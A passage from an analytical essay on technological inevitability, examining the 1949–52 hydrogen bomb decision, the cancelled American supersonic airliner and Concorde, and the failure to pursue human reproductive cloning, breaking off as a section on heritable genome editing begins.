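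The separation was incomplete, however. In 1944 Oppenheimer himself had recommended boosters as a stage on the way to the Super, and in 1949 some of the same people would have worked on both. Research that a government permits can bring it closer to a technology it has renounced.

Galison and Bernstein find other weaknesses. The majority thought it safe to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did, while the minority made the promise depend on Soviet restraint, and neither group explained why it disagreed with the other. The members also did not say why they had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 but opposed it as soon as others wanted to speed it up. Nor was the majority entirely clear about how long its refusal should last. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reported that Oppenheimer said at a 1954 hearing that he had not meant a permanent refusal, and that the government's lawyer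 confronted him with the word "never". That word was in the majority's annex, but the next sentence gave Oppenheimer some support, saying that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon until the climate of world opinion changed.

### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commissioners voted three to two against the Super, and for a few weeks its opponents seemed to be winning. Its supporters then made their case to Truman. McMahon asked what the moral difference was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. DuBridge answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, there was no reason to make it worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon while the United States did not. Dean Acheson, the secretary of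 state, listened to Oppenheimer, came away baffled, and asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

On January 31, 1950, Acheson and the defence secretary, joined reluctantly by the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, at least as far as a test, at a cost of $100–200 million. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. Nobody yet knew whether the weapon would work, but in March he secretly ordered preparations for producing it, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had turned out to be a Soviet spy.

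Scientists had kept the idea alive since 1942 and brought it to the politicians, which is the best evidence in this case for a push from inside the field. Galison and Bernstein conclude that the weapon originated in the scientific community, and that neither the armed forces nor industry had lobbied hard for it at first. The public had little chance to ask for it, because most people learned of the secret debate only after a senator mentioned the Super on television in November 1949. A poll around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of building it and 18% against, but respondents were almost evenly divided over whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail.

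Scientists on both sides believed they had shaped Truman's decision. Galison and Bernstein doubt that they did, and think the needs and values of Truman and Acheson may have determined the decision. They call it "virtually inevitable" given Truman's inclinations, his concern about Congress and public opinion, and his respect for Acheson. That judgment depends on what Truman would choose, so it does not support the inevitability claim.

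### The idea of 1951

The government now had a programme but no working design. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that when Truman decided, "there was really no clear technical program that could be followed". Calculations at Los Alamos soon showed that the optimism of late 1949 had a very shaky basis. Bethe thought extra people would not have produced more progress before early 1951, because nobody knew which direction to go in.

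Other evidence supports his account. In 1950, Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that a fusion reaction in the existing design would probably die out. Estimates of the tritium required kept rising, and in November the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, warned Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs. Recruiting was also difficult. Richard Feynman turned down an invitation to join, and the physicist John Wheeler set up a branch of the project at Princeton because the theorists he wanted would not move to Los Alamos. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 brought back some of the reluctant scientists, including Bethe, who had refused in February. He said he returned mainly in the hope of proving that the weapon was impossible.

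In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different way to use a fission explosion to set off the fusion fuel. They issued a secret report on March 9, more than thirteen months after Truman's decision. In June Oppenheimer chaired a meeting at Princeton where Teller presented the new approach, and Dean recalled that everyone at the table left enthusiastic. Within four days Dean had committed the Commission to a new plant that was not in its budget. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded the first device built on the new principle, code-named Mike, on Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs.

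The committee gave better than even odds of success within five years, and that forecast held up, since Mike came after three. But the science in 1949 was less ready than even the opponents believed. Oppenheimer admitted that the members had been thinking of more or less one design at the time, and Dean said that this design would probably never have worked.

It is uncertain whether the new idea was inevitable. In 1952 Bethe attributed it to a series of accidents and said that the results of 1950 would have led nearly any other scientist to give up. Teller presented it as a natural outgrowth of earlier work and said it would have appeared years sooner if Los Alamos had tried harder. Galison and Bernstein point out the irony that Teller's critics were the ones praising his genius. Oppenheimer might have delayed the idea if it was a routine next step, but not if it was an inspiration.

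The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on a similar principle in November 1955. Soviet scientists knew by then that the Americans had succeeded, and may have learned something from the fallout. Their bomb is therefore weaker evidence of multiple discovery than a fully independent invention would be.

### "Technically sweet"

In April 1954 Oppenheimer appeared before a board that was deciding whether he was a security risk. He was accused, among other things, of opposing the hydrogen bomb and then slowing it down. He testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", a remark that leaders of AI companies have since echoed. He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. The government withdrew his clearance that summer, a decision it vacated in 2022.

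The sentences around it in Polenberg's transcript give it a narrower meaning. Oppenheimer was discussing whether the committee would have given the same advice in 1949 if it had known about the 1951 design. He gave the atomic bomb as an example, saying he did not think anybody had opposed making it and that the debates were about what to do with it afterwards. He then said he could not well imagine that the 1949 report would have had the same tone with the later knowledge, though other members might disagree.

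Most of this describes how scientists behave. Oppenheimer gave an example and used it to guess what his committee would have done, but he gave no reason why people ought to behave this way. His opening words, "it is my judgment in these things", leave some room for reading it as a rule he accepted. If he meant it as a defence, the atomic bomb was an awkward example. Bethe told the same board that the scientists had started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan, too late to affect whether anyone built it.

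The board suspected Oppenheimer of worse motives, so it helped him to suggest that he had turned from opponent to supporter because the design had improved. The remark also does not fit everything he did, since he was arguing about what to do before the technical success had come. In 1952, when the sweet design was well on its way to a test, he served on a State Department panel that tried to head off that test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union.

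The remark is also hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's statement, in the same testimony, that the committee had objected to the weapon itself and not to its chances of working. If the objection was moral, a better design should not have removed it. Bethe's view of his own position suggests a possible explanation. Asked whether his attitude in 1949 would have been different if the new idea had existed, he said that it might have been. Once the weapon was likely to be possible, he thought the United States should have it first. A working design meant that the Soviet Union could probably find one too. In 1954 Oppenheimer similarly doubted that the United States could ever have prevented the Soviet Union from going ahead. The technical advance therefore mattered to both men partly because of what it implied about a rival, apart from any beauty they saw in the problem.

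The sweetness of the design ended most of the quarrels, attracted people who had stayed away and made the programme move fast. But Truman had already ordered the work when the scientists had only a bad design. In this case the government funded the programme because it feared the Soviet Union, and the programme then produced the attractive science.

### How the scientists changed sides

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading physicists moved between supporting and opposing the hydrogen bomb, some of them several times. Popular accounts instead divide them into a camp led by Teller and another led by Oppenheimer.

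| | Wartime | Late 1945 | 1947–48 | Autumn 1949 | After Truman's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Backed the new design in 1951 |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if others also held back | Worked on it |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
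| Bethe | Did not oppose it | Did not oppose it | Did not oppose it | Against | Worked on it |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

Some of these changes were very quick. On October 21, 1949, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the annex that said nobody should ever produce it. He later gave Conant much of the credit for changing his mind. Fermi and Rabi, who leaned towards going ahead on the Saturday of the committee's meeting, wrote their condemnation of the weapon the next day.

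For most of the decade, the scientists' opinions followed politics. If scientific momentum had been in control, we would expect them to have followed the state of the science. Support fell after Hiroshima and recovered when the talks on international control failed. Opinion split after the Soviet test, and support grew again with the war in Korea. The important exception is the idea of 1951, which Galison and Bernstein regard as the real turning point for most of the scientists, although several of them had already started work on the bomb by then.

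Galison and Bernstein distinguish three arguments that scientists made for why somebody had to build the Super. Teller often argued that science by its nature pursues such questions and that nobody could stop it. He and others also argued that scientists owed it to the public to find out what was possible, and should leave the use of the results to elected leaders. The third argument was that one of two hostile states would certainly build the bomb, so American scientists had to make sure the United States built it first. Only the third argument depends on a rival, and it was the one that brought Bethe back to the project.

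### What restraint would have cost

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He gave his answer in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, after the government declassified nearly all of the committee's report in 1974. York assumed that the United States would have renounced the Super but continued with boosters and better fission bombs, and that the Soviet Union would have ignored its example. By his account, the Soviet Union had begun its own high-priority programme at about the same time as the United States.

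York starts with the actual dates. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. York argues that this was not a Super, since it was probably smaller than the 500,000-ton pure fission bomb the United States had exploded in November 1952. The Soviet Union first tested a true Super in November 1955, with a yield of a few million tons. The United States had tested one that a plane could carry twenty months earlier, in March 1954.

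In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union still gets its Super in November 1955, and the United States starts a crash programme when it detects the Soviet test of August 1953. The real programme took two years and nine months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same pace, the later programme would have reached its test in the spring of 1956. York thought that better computers and the results of booster research could have brought this forward to as early as September 1955. The United States would therefore have been anywhere from a few months ahead to a few months behind. Either way, turning one successful test into a large stock of weapons would have taken years, and the United States had more capacity to produce them.

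York thought it more likely that, without Mike, the Soviet Super would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans had built one. Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed, and would have had no fallout from it to study. A delay might also have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power, and York thought them more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the chance of a successful agreement at much less than even, but believed that an agreement would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

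Officials in 1950 did not have these dates. Los Alamos had assumed that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb until 1952, and John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, concluded from the early Soviet bomb that the laboratory should stop relying on any Soviet timetable. York's calculation shows that restraint would probably have been safe, but not that Truman could have known it. This objection applies less to the committee's argument, because it relied on the American stock of atomic bombs rather than on slow Soviet progress.

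York also measures safety mostly by how much damage each side could do. The Joint Chiefs also worried about diplomacy and morale, and the chemist Harold Urey warned that a Soviet Union with the only hydrogen bombs might demand surrender. Large American stocks of fission bombs would have made such an ultimatum unlikely to work, but they might not have prevented a panic, given how officials reacted in 1949 to a Soviet test that their own scientists had predicted.

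The most serious difficulty for York's argument is the idea Teller and Ulam had in 1951. York needs it to be hard enough that Soviet scientists would have taken years longer to find it without Mike, but easy enough that Americans would have found it on schedule after 1953. He has some grounds for treating the two sides differently, since he thought the Americans were ahead in developing nuclear weapons. But by his own account, Teller and Ulam had the idea during the last calculations for a test that the United States had added in response to the Soviet bomb. If the United States had shown restraint, that test might never have taken place. If Bethe was right that the idea was an unpredictable inspiration, the Americans could have missed it for years, and someone in the Soviet Union could have had it first.

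Even if we accept all of York's dates, they give some support to Teller's 1945 letter. In both scenarios that York describes in detail, each side ends up with the hydrogen bomb. The first one explodes about three years later than Mike did. Those three years would have been Teller's "some years", and they would have begun just before Stalin died.

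## Supersonic passenger aircraft

Congress ended the American supersonic airliner project in 1971, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs. We can therefore see what those countries gained by continuing, whereas York could only estimate what would have happened if the United States had held back from the hydrogen bomb.

### The next step after jets

The Bell X-1, a rocket plane, first flew faster than sound in 1947. By the late 1950s the US Air Force was buying supersonic bombers and airlines were replacing propeller planes with jets, which made air travel boom. Boeing had used its experience with jet bombers to build the 707 airliner, and many people expected supersonic bombers to lead to supersonic airliners in the same way. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) found that supporters called the supersonic transport, or SST, the "next logical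 step" in aviation. Edward Boland, who led them in the House of Representatives, thought the SST continued a trend that had produced faster horses, trains, ships and cars.

The United States might still have waited if other countries had not started first. In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build a supersonic airliner, the Concorde. President de Gaulle wanted to restore French prestige, and Britain was trying to join the European Common Market. The Soviet Union was designing the very similar Tu-144. In June 1963 Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, and a day later President Kennedy announced an American programme. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history of the project, officials seem to have realised that the aircraft was premature but saw no escape from international competition. Their reasoning was another instance of the replacement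 argument, with export sales at stake.

Kennedy called the supersonic airliner aviation's "logical next development", but he didn't treat it as inevitable. He capped the government's contribution at $750 million and listed three dangers that could justify changing or ending the programme: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much.

The sales forecasts were high. Concorde's backers expected to sell about 150, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the American programme, predicted a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. By October 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 delivery positions for Boeing's plane. Najeeb Halaby, who had headed the FAA under Kennedy, said supersonic airliners were coming "as surely as tomorrow" and people would be flying in them by 1980.

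These reservations were poor evidence of what passengers wanted. Reserving a plane cost an airline far less than buying one, and American airlines felt they had to have SSTs if their foreign competitors did. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates in Kennedy's proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program".

### Booms over Oklahoma City

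An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, like the bow wave of a boat, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. The boom is heard along the plane's whole supersonic route, over a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure its strength as a sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal predicted that the public would accept a boom of 1 pound, would probably react to 2 pounds, especially at night, and would find 2.5 pounds like thunder at close range.

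The FAA tested these predictions on Oklahoma City. Between February 3 and July 30, 1964, military planes made 1,253 sonic booms over the city, usually eight a day, from 7 a.m. into the afternoon. The planned strength was 1 to 1.5 pounds per square foot for the first twelve weeks and up to 2 pounds after that, and the actual average was about 1.3.

University of Chicago researchers surveyed the residents and found that 73% said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, while about a quarter said they could not. More than 15,000 people complained, and nearly 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and cracked plaster. The FAA emphasised that a large majority could learn to live with the booms.

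The 73% probably overstates how tolerant the country would have been, because many jobs in Oklahoma City depended on an air force base and an FAA centre, and the planes did not fly at night. The FAA's interpretation of the result was also questionable. A product that three-quarters of people like will probably sell very well, and the others need not buy it, but nobody under the flight path could decline the boom. A quarter of the residents would have had to put up with something they found intolerable so that other people could save a few hours.

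William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard–MIT particle accelerator, made this a national issue. In 1967 he helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran in his spare time. According to the handbook he compiled, a single flight would leave a "bang zone" 50 miles wide and 2,000 miles long. That is 100,000 square miles, or about 3% of the 48 contiguous states.

In 1968, the director of the FAA's SST programme still said that people would come to accept sonic booms, as they had accepted the side effects of other kinds of transport. But in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land. In *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, Maharishi (2026) traces the ban to opinion surveys that showed concern about the noise.

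### Fuel and seats

The boom was also an economic problem. A larger plane can spread its costs over more seats, but it weighs more, and a heavier plane makes a stronger boom. Boeing won the American contract with a wing that swung back for fast flight, but abandoned the design in 1968 because the machinery weighed too much. The FAA then chose a bigger plane. An unnamed official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." Kennedy had asked for a weight of 350,000 pounds and a boom below 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed. The new plane, the Boeing 2707, weighed 750,000 pounds and had an expected boom of 2 pounds per square foot at cruising speed and 3.5 while accelerating.

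Supersonic flight takes a lot of fuel because the plane has to keep supplying the energy in the shock waves. Earlier gains in airliner speed had mostly not reduced fuel economy so much. Bell gives figures for Concorde and the Boeing 747, a subsonic jet that entered service in 1970, both with every seat full. The last two rows of the table follow from his figures.

| | Boeing 747 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
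| Passengers | 400 | 112 |
| Fuel per hour (pounds) | 22,400 | 75,000 |
| Fuel per passenger-mile (pounds) | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Passenger-miles per hour | about 249,000 | about 129,000 |
| Fuel per passenger over 3,500 miles (pounds) | 315 | 2,030 |

By Bell's figures, a passenger crossing the Atlantic on Concorde used more than six times as much fuel as one on a 747. The true ratio was probably lower, because the same figures imply that a full Concorde would burn about 227,000 pounds of fuel over 3,500 miles, and its tanks held only about 210,000 pounds. *Concorde (SST) Landing* (1976), a summary of a Senate vote by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, puts fuel use per passenger at three times that of a subsonic plane.

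The 747 also carried so many people that it produced almost twice as many passenger-miles as Concorde in each hour of flight. Supporters had expected speed to pay for itself, because a faster plane can make more trips in a day. Engineers had improved on the 707 by adding either seats or speed, and adding seats was cheaper.

The larger American SST would have compared better, since it was supposed to carry nearly 300 people at 1,800 miles an hour. The Department of Transportation multiplied seats by speed and called the plane twice as productive as a 747. This calculation left out the fuel, the short range, the lack of cargo space and the time on the ground, which a faster plane doesn't shorten.

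Airlines also had few routes on which an SST could fly fast. Once countries restricted sonic booms over land, Concorde could use its full speed only over water, and its range of about 4,000 miles let it cross the Atlantic nonstop but not the Pacific.

### The votes of 1971

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he ordered two reviews of the programme. Panels of government officials returned highly unfavourable reports, and outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending it. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that all three dangers on Kennedy's list had come to pass. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport, and his officials tried to keep both reviews confidential. Kennedy's conditions had little force on their own because the people who had to apply them wanted the project to continue.

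The dispute moved to Congress, where many supporters of the SST argued that nobody could stop the plane from being built. Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada told Bell that the only question was who would build it. He thought that if the United States did not, it would lose jobs and spend its money on foreign aircraft. James McClure of Idaho and Robert Taft of Ohio added that, since someone would build an SST anyway, an American one would be safer because other countries might care less about the environment.

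The government also made economic claims. Treasury Secretary John Connally said the plane could improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over 20 years. The economist Milton Friedman called the government's arguments "demonstrable fallacies", and critics pointed out that the arguments ignored what Americans would spend abroad after flying there. Labour and industry groups promised 150,000 jobs, though Boeing had only 4,800 SST jobs in Seattle at the end of 1970. Other supporters did not want to waste the more than $800 million already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that by this reasoning the case for continuing would be even stronger after the government had wasted $1.8 billion.

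Opponents objected on economic and environmental grounds. Garwin testified that the plane would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, Nixon's chief environmental adviser, warned that 500 SSTs could greatly increase the water vapour in the stratosphere, which might change the climate and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The objections about noise and cost have held up better than the one about ozone, a threat that now looks smaller than many people feared. In 1995 the atmospheric scientist David Fahey and colleagues estimated that a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by 1–2%.

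Some members rejected the appeal to progress itself. Representative Michael Harrington of Massachusetts said that people do not have to develop every technology they can. Mike McCormack of Washington State, where Boeing was based, largely agreed that society must distinguish between what it can do and what it should aim for, but he voted for the plane because his constituents wanted it.

In December 1970, the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the SST's funding. After a deadlock with the House, Congress agreed to keep paying until the end of March. By then the House had changed its rules so that votes on amendments went on the public record. On March 18, 1971, it voted to remove the money, then confirmed the decision in a roll call, 215 to 204. Nixon reportedly telephoned wavering senators, but on March 24 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funds (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress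 > Senate > Vote 23*). In *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon (1971) said the vote could be taken as a reversal of America's tradition of leading in science and technology.

In May the House voted 201 to 195 to revive the programme with the money set aside for closing it. By then, Time reported, Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers and dispersed its design team. The Senate rejected the plan a week later, 58 to 37.

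Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress to find out why the SST lost. He concluded that the economic and environmental opponents could not have won without each other, and that more of the members who switched sides gave economic reasons than environmental ones. Neither building the plane nor halting it was inevitable. If three senators had changed sides on March 24, the Senate would have restored the money.

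### What the other countries gained

Mary Goldring, business editor of *The Economist*, told a congressional committee in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde project years earlier if it had judged the project by value for money. She thought Britain stayed in because of the treaty, the embarrassment of withdrawing and 60,000 jobs. These are the institutional pressures that Hughes described, and they kept the project going despite little demand from customers.

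In January 1973 Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, several months before the oil crisis made fuel much more expensive. The builders completed 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and only 14 entered commercial service, all with the British and French national airlines. In 1962 the two governments had expected to spend £150–170 million on developing the plane, but they spent more than £1 billion.

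British Airways and Air France began scheduled Concorde flights on January 21, 1976. Air France stopped in May 2003 and British Airways in October, three years after the aircraft's only fatal crash. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only a few months, until June 1978.

Halaby was right that people would be flying in an SST by 1980, but very few people did. Some passengers were willing to pay a high fare to cross the Atlantic in half the time, and the airlines could apparently run Concorde at a profit once taxpayers had covered most of its development cost. But demand was far too small to cover that cost.

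The replacement argument was also half right. Other countries built the plane that the United States gave up, as Cannon and others had warned. But no American airline bought one, so the feared surge in imports never came. Europe may have benefited indirectly. Some people credit the Concorde partnership with preparing the way for Airbus, which became Boeing's main competitor by selling subsonic planes.

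Research continued after the American vote and Concorde's commercial failure. From 1990 to 1999 NASA worked on a 300-seat airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound, but no company built it. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, designed to fly just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower running costs, so Boeing dropped it the next year and developed the slower, more efficient plane that became the 787. Engineers evidently still found high speed attractive, but their interest was not enough to produce a faster airliner.

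### The revival

Engineers now have two ways to reduce the boom. One is to fly only slightly faster than sound, at a height where the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. This works because sound travels faster in the warmer air below. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test plane, the XB-1, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). But it limits a plane to roughly 760 miles an hour over the ground, depending on the weather. That is little more than half Concorde's top speed.

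The other way is to change the plane's shape. NASA's X-59 has a very long, thin nose that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a soft thump. It first flew in October 2025 and went supersonic on June 5, 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). NASA plans to fly it over American communities and ask residents what they think of the sound. The X-59 is a research aircraft and will never carry passengers.

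The law is changing too. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban by December 3, but the agency did not publish its proposal until July 2, 2026. The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom at the ground stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. The FAA took public comments until August 17 and aims to finish this rule and separate rules on takeoff and landing noise by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar purpose in March 2026, which was awaiting action in the Senate that summer.

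Boom hopes to have an airliner, the Overture, in service around 2029. If it succeeds, Barnett and colleagues could cite this as a ban that only delayed the inevitable. NASA and several companies kept returning to the problem. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA also acknowledged in 1973 that the ban could change as the technology improved.

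But the planes that the FAA would now permit differ from the Boeing 2707 in their sonic boom, which mattered most to people on the ground. Shurcliff's supporters objected to the boom, and 55 years later engineers are designing planes to avoid it. Regulation therefore affected what kind of aircraft companies are developing, as well as when.

The ban also can't explain why no SST has carried passengers since 2003. It never applied over the open Atlantic, where Concorde flew for 27 years, and any airline could have ordered a successor for the same routes. Supporters of the new rule can reply that the market for a plane confined to ocean routes is too small to repay its development, and that overland routes could change this. They may be right, but then whether the technology arrives depends on what regulators allow and what airlines will buy, which contradicts the claim that it is inevitable.

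Giving up the SST was unusually easy, which limits what we can learn from the case about other technologies. Passengers had a close substitute, because a 747 took them to the same places for less money, though the trip was a few hours longer. The SST also offered no military advantage, since air forces already had supersonic aircraft. A country that let others go first risked losing some prestige and export sales, but its rivals could not use their airliners to threaten it.

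## Human cloning, heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria

Other countries built a supersonic airliner even though Congress gave up on one, but in three cases from biology, hardly anyone has gone ahead. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although researchers have been able to clone human embryos since 2013. One scientist has produced babies from gene-edited embryos, and his own country imprisoned him. In 2024 a group of biologists warned against building "mirror" bacteria, which some of them had hoped to build.

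Resistance to human cloning came after cloning had worked in animals, resistance to heritable genome editing came after its first use in people, and resistance to mirror bacteria came at least a decade before anyone could attempt to create them.

### Dolly and the people who wanted to follow

Biologists cloned frogs as early as 1957, according to *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, but most thought it was impossible to clone a mammal from an adult's cell. Then Dolly the sheep was born in Scotland on July 5, 1996. Roslin Institute's *The Life of Dolly* explains that Ian Wilmut's team cloned her from a cell of a six-year-old ewe while looking for better ways to produce genetically modified livestock. Nobody had asked the team to clone people, but in the week after the announcement in February 1997, the institute received 3,000 phone calls, some from bereaved families who wanted to know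 whether it could clone the people they had lost.

The method worked very rarely. According to Macintosh's *Human Cloning*, the team fused 277 eggs with donor cells, obtained 29 embryos fit to transfer, and placed them in 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant. Dolly was the only lamb from 29 transferred embryos (3.4%), or from 277 fused eggs (0.4%).

The Stanford law professor Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, lists the people who announced in the years after Dolly that they would clone a human being despite these odds. Richard Seed, a physicist, seems to have done nothing further. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told it to clone people, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped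 it. Their company, Clonaid, then moved to the Bahamas and claimed 14 cloned babies by 2004. Clonaid let nobody test the babies, and few people believed the claim.

Meanwhile, trained researchers were finding human and monkey embryos much harder to clone than sheep. They wanted stem cells, which they hoped to turn into tissue that a patient's body would not reject. A South Korean team's reports of success in 2004 and 2005 turned out to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs and cloned human embryos in 2013. The group did not try to start a pregnancy with them.

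In January 2018 Chinese researchers reported the births of the first monkeys cloned from body cells. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* reported a second group of clones in 2019. In 2024 Liao, Zhang and colleagues reported a cloned rhesus monkey in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, along with a long series of failures with the older method.

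| Reported | Animal | Embryos transferred | Pregnancies | Born alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Sheep (Dolly) | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque | about 80 | 6 | 2 |
| 2019 | Long-tailed macaque | 325 | 16 | about 5 |
| 2024, older method | Rhesus monkey | 484 | 22 | 1, which died within a day |
| 2024, new method | Rhesus monkey | 11 | 2 | 1, healthy at two years |

The result in the last row may be a breakthrough, but a single survivor cannot establish a success rate. The team also needed 113 cloned embryos to get the 11 it transferred. With the older method, 96 surrogate mothers received embryos and none raised an infant. The odds in humans might be better or worse, and nobody can find out without exposing women and babies to the risk. Researchers probably know enough to attempt human cloning, but they could learn to do it safely only through experiments that almost no hospital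 would allow.

### Bans without a treaty

Governments reacted quickly to Dolly. In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, adopted a declaration that reproductive cloning should not be permitted, and the World Health Organization passed a resolution against it the following year. Neither document is legally binding, but many countries also passed laws banning the practice. UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) lists penalties including up to 15 years in prison in Australia for placing a cloned embryo in a woman's body and up to five years in Belgium for reproductive cloning.

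In August 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to draw up a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Almost every government that spoke in the debate wanted to forbid it, but some states would accept only a ban that also covered cloning embryos for research, which Britain, China and others meant to allow. After nearly four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against "all forms of human cloning" that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, with Germany in favor and France against.

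China, India and France were among the 34 countries that voted against, but the United Nations press release reports that all three said they remained opposed to reproductive cloning. It also reports that Singapore's delegate complained that others had hijacked a plan on which there was still unanimity. The treaty failed because its supporters could not agree on how much related research to ban along with reproductive cloning, which they all opposed.

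Some specialists then concluded that human clones were coming. In 2007 a research institute of the United Nations University published a report, *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*. According to United Nations University (2007), the report advised the world to outlaw reproductive cloning quickly or prepare to protect clones from abuse and discrimination. Brendan Tobin, a barrister and co-author, went further, telling the news agency IPS that "human clones are absolutely inevitable" and would probably be sharing the planet with us soon. Nineteen years later, there is no global treaty banning reproductive cloning and no known human clone.

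### Did people object, or did they not want it?

One explanation is that people judged cloning wrong and stopped it. Public opinion has been hostile. A 2001 Gallup poll found that 7% of Americans considered human cloning morally acceptable. The figure has never risen above 16%, and in May 2026 it was 9%. Opinion has barely changed in 25 years, even though supporters of new technologies often predict that the public will get used to them, as an FAA official predicted of sonic booms. The reaction seems milder than revulsion, though. A survey described on a BMJ blog found that Americans felt mainly anxious and curious about the idea.

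Moral disapproval is only a partial explanation, however. Greely points out that many countries never banned human cloning and that some of them have more urgent problems than catching cloners. Nine per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people. If even a few thousand of them badly wanted a clone and could pay, a clinic somewhere would have had a reason to advertise.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone wanted a human clone. Infertile couples have other ways to have children. A clone of a dead child would have the same genes but grow up to be a different person. Animal cloning is legal and has become fairly routine, but the companies that clone dogs and polo ponies still serve small markets. Researchers also lost much of their interest in cloned embryos after 2006, when the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary body cells into cells similar to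 embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos.

Greely is not convinced by this, because there are still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists and egocentric billionaires, some of whom are openly seeking immortality. He calls the absence of any attempt "a real mystery".

The timing favours the second explanation. Around 2000, people were announcing plans to clone humans, although nobody could keep a cloned human embryo alive for a week. Researchers could do this by 2013, but Greely knew of nobody who announced such a plan after that. Laws and public opinion had hardly changed in the meantime, so they can't easily account for the drop. But the idea was no longer new, stem-cell researchers had a better method, and anyone who wanted to make scientific history with an embryo could try editing its genes instead.

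But disapproval probably did matter for the few researchers who had the skill. They had licences, jobs and reputations to lose, and Mitalipov's team stopped at the embryo stage. Seed and the Raëlians badly wanted to make a clone but didn't know how. A rich enough customer might have paid skilled researchers to make one, but as far as anyone knows, none has tried.

This history counts against the second premise of the argument from momentum, that someone builds a technology once the science is ready, because the attempts stopped even as the science advanced. The same history is much weaker evidence that people can refuse a technology that many want.

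### He Jiankui's experiment

More people have a reason to want heritable genome editing, or changing an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. Such editing became a practical possibility in 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

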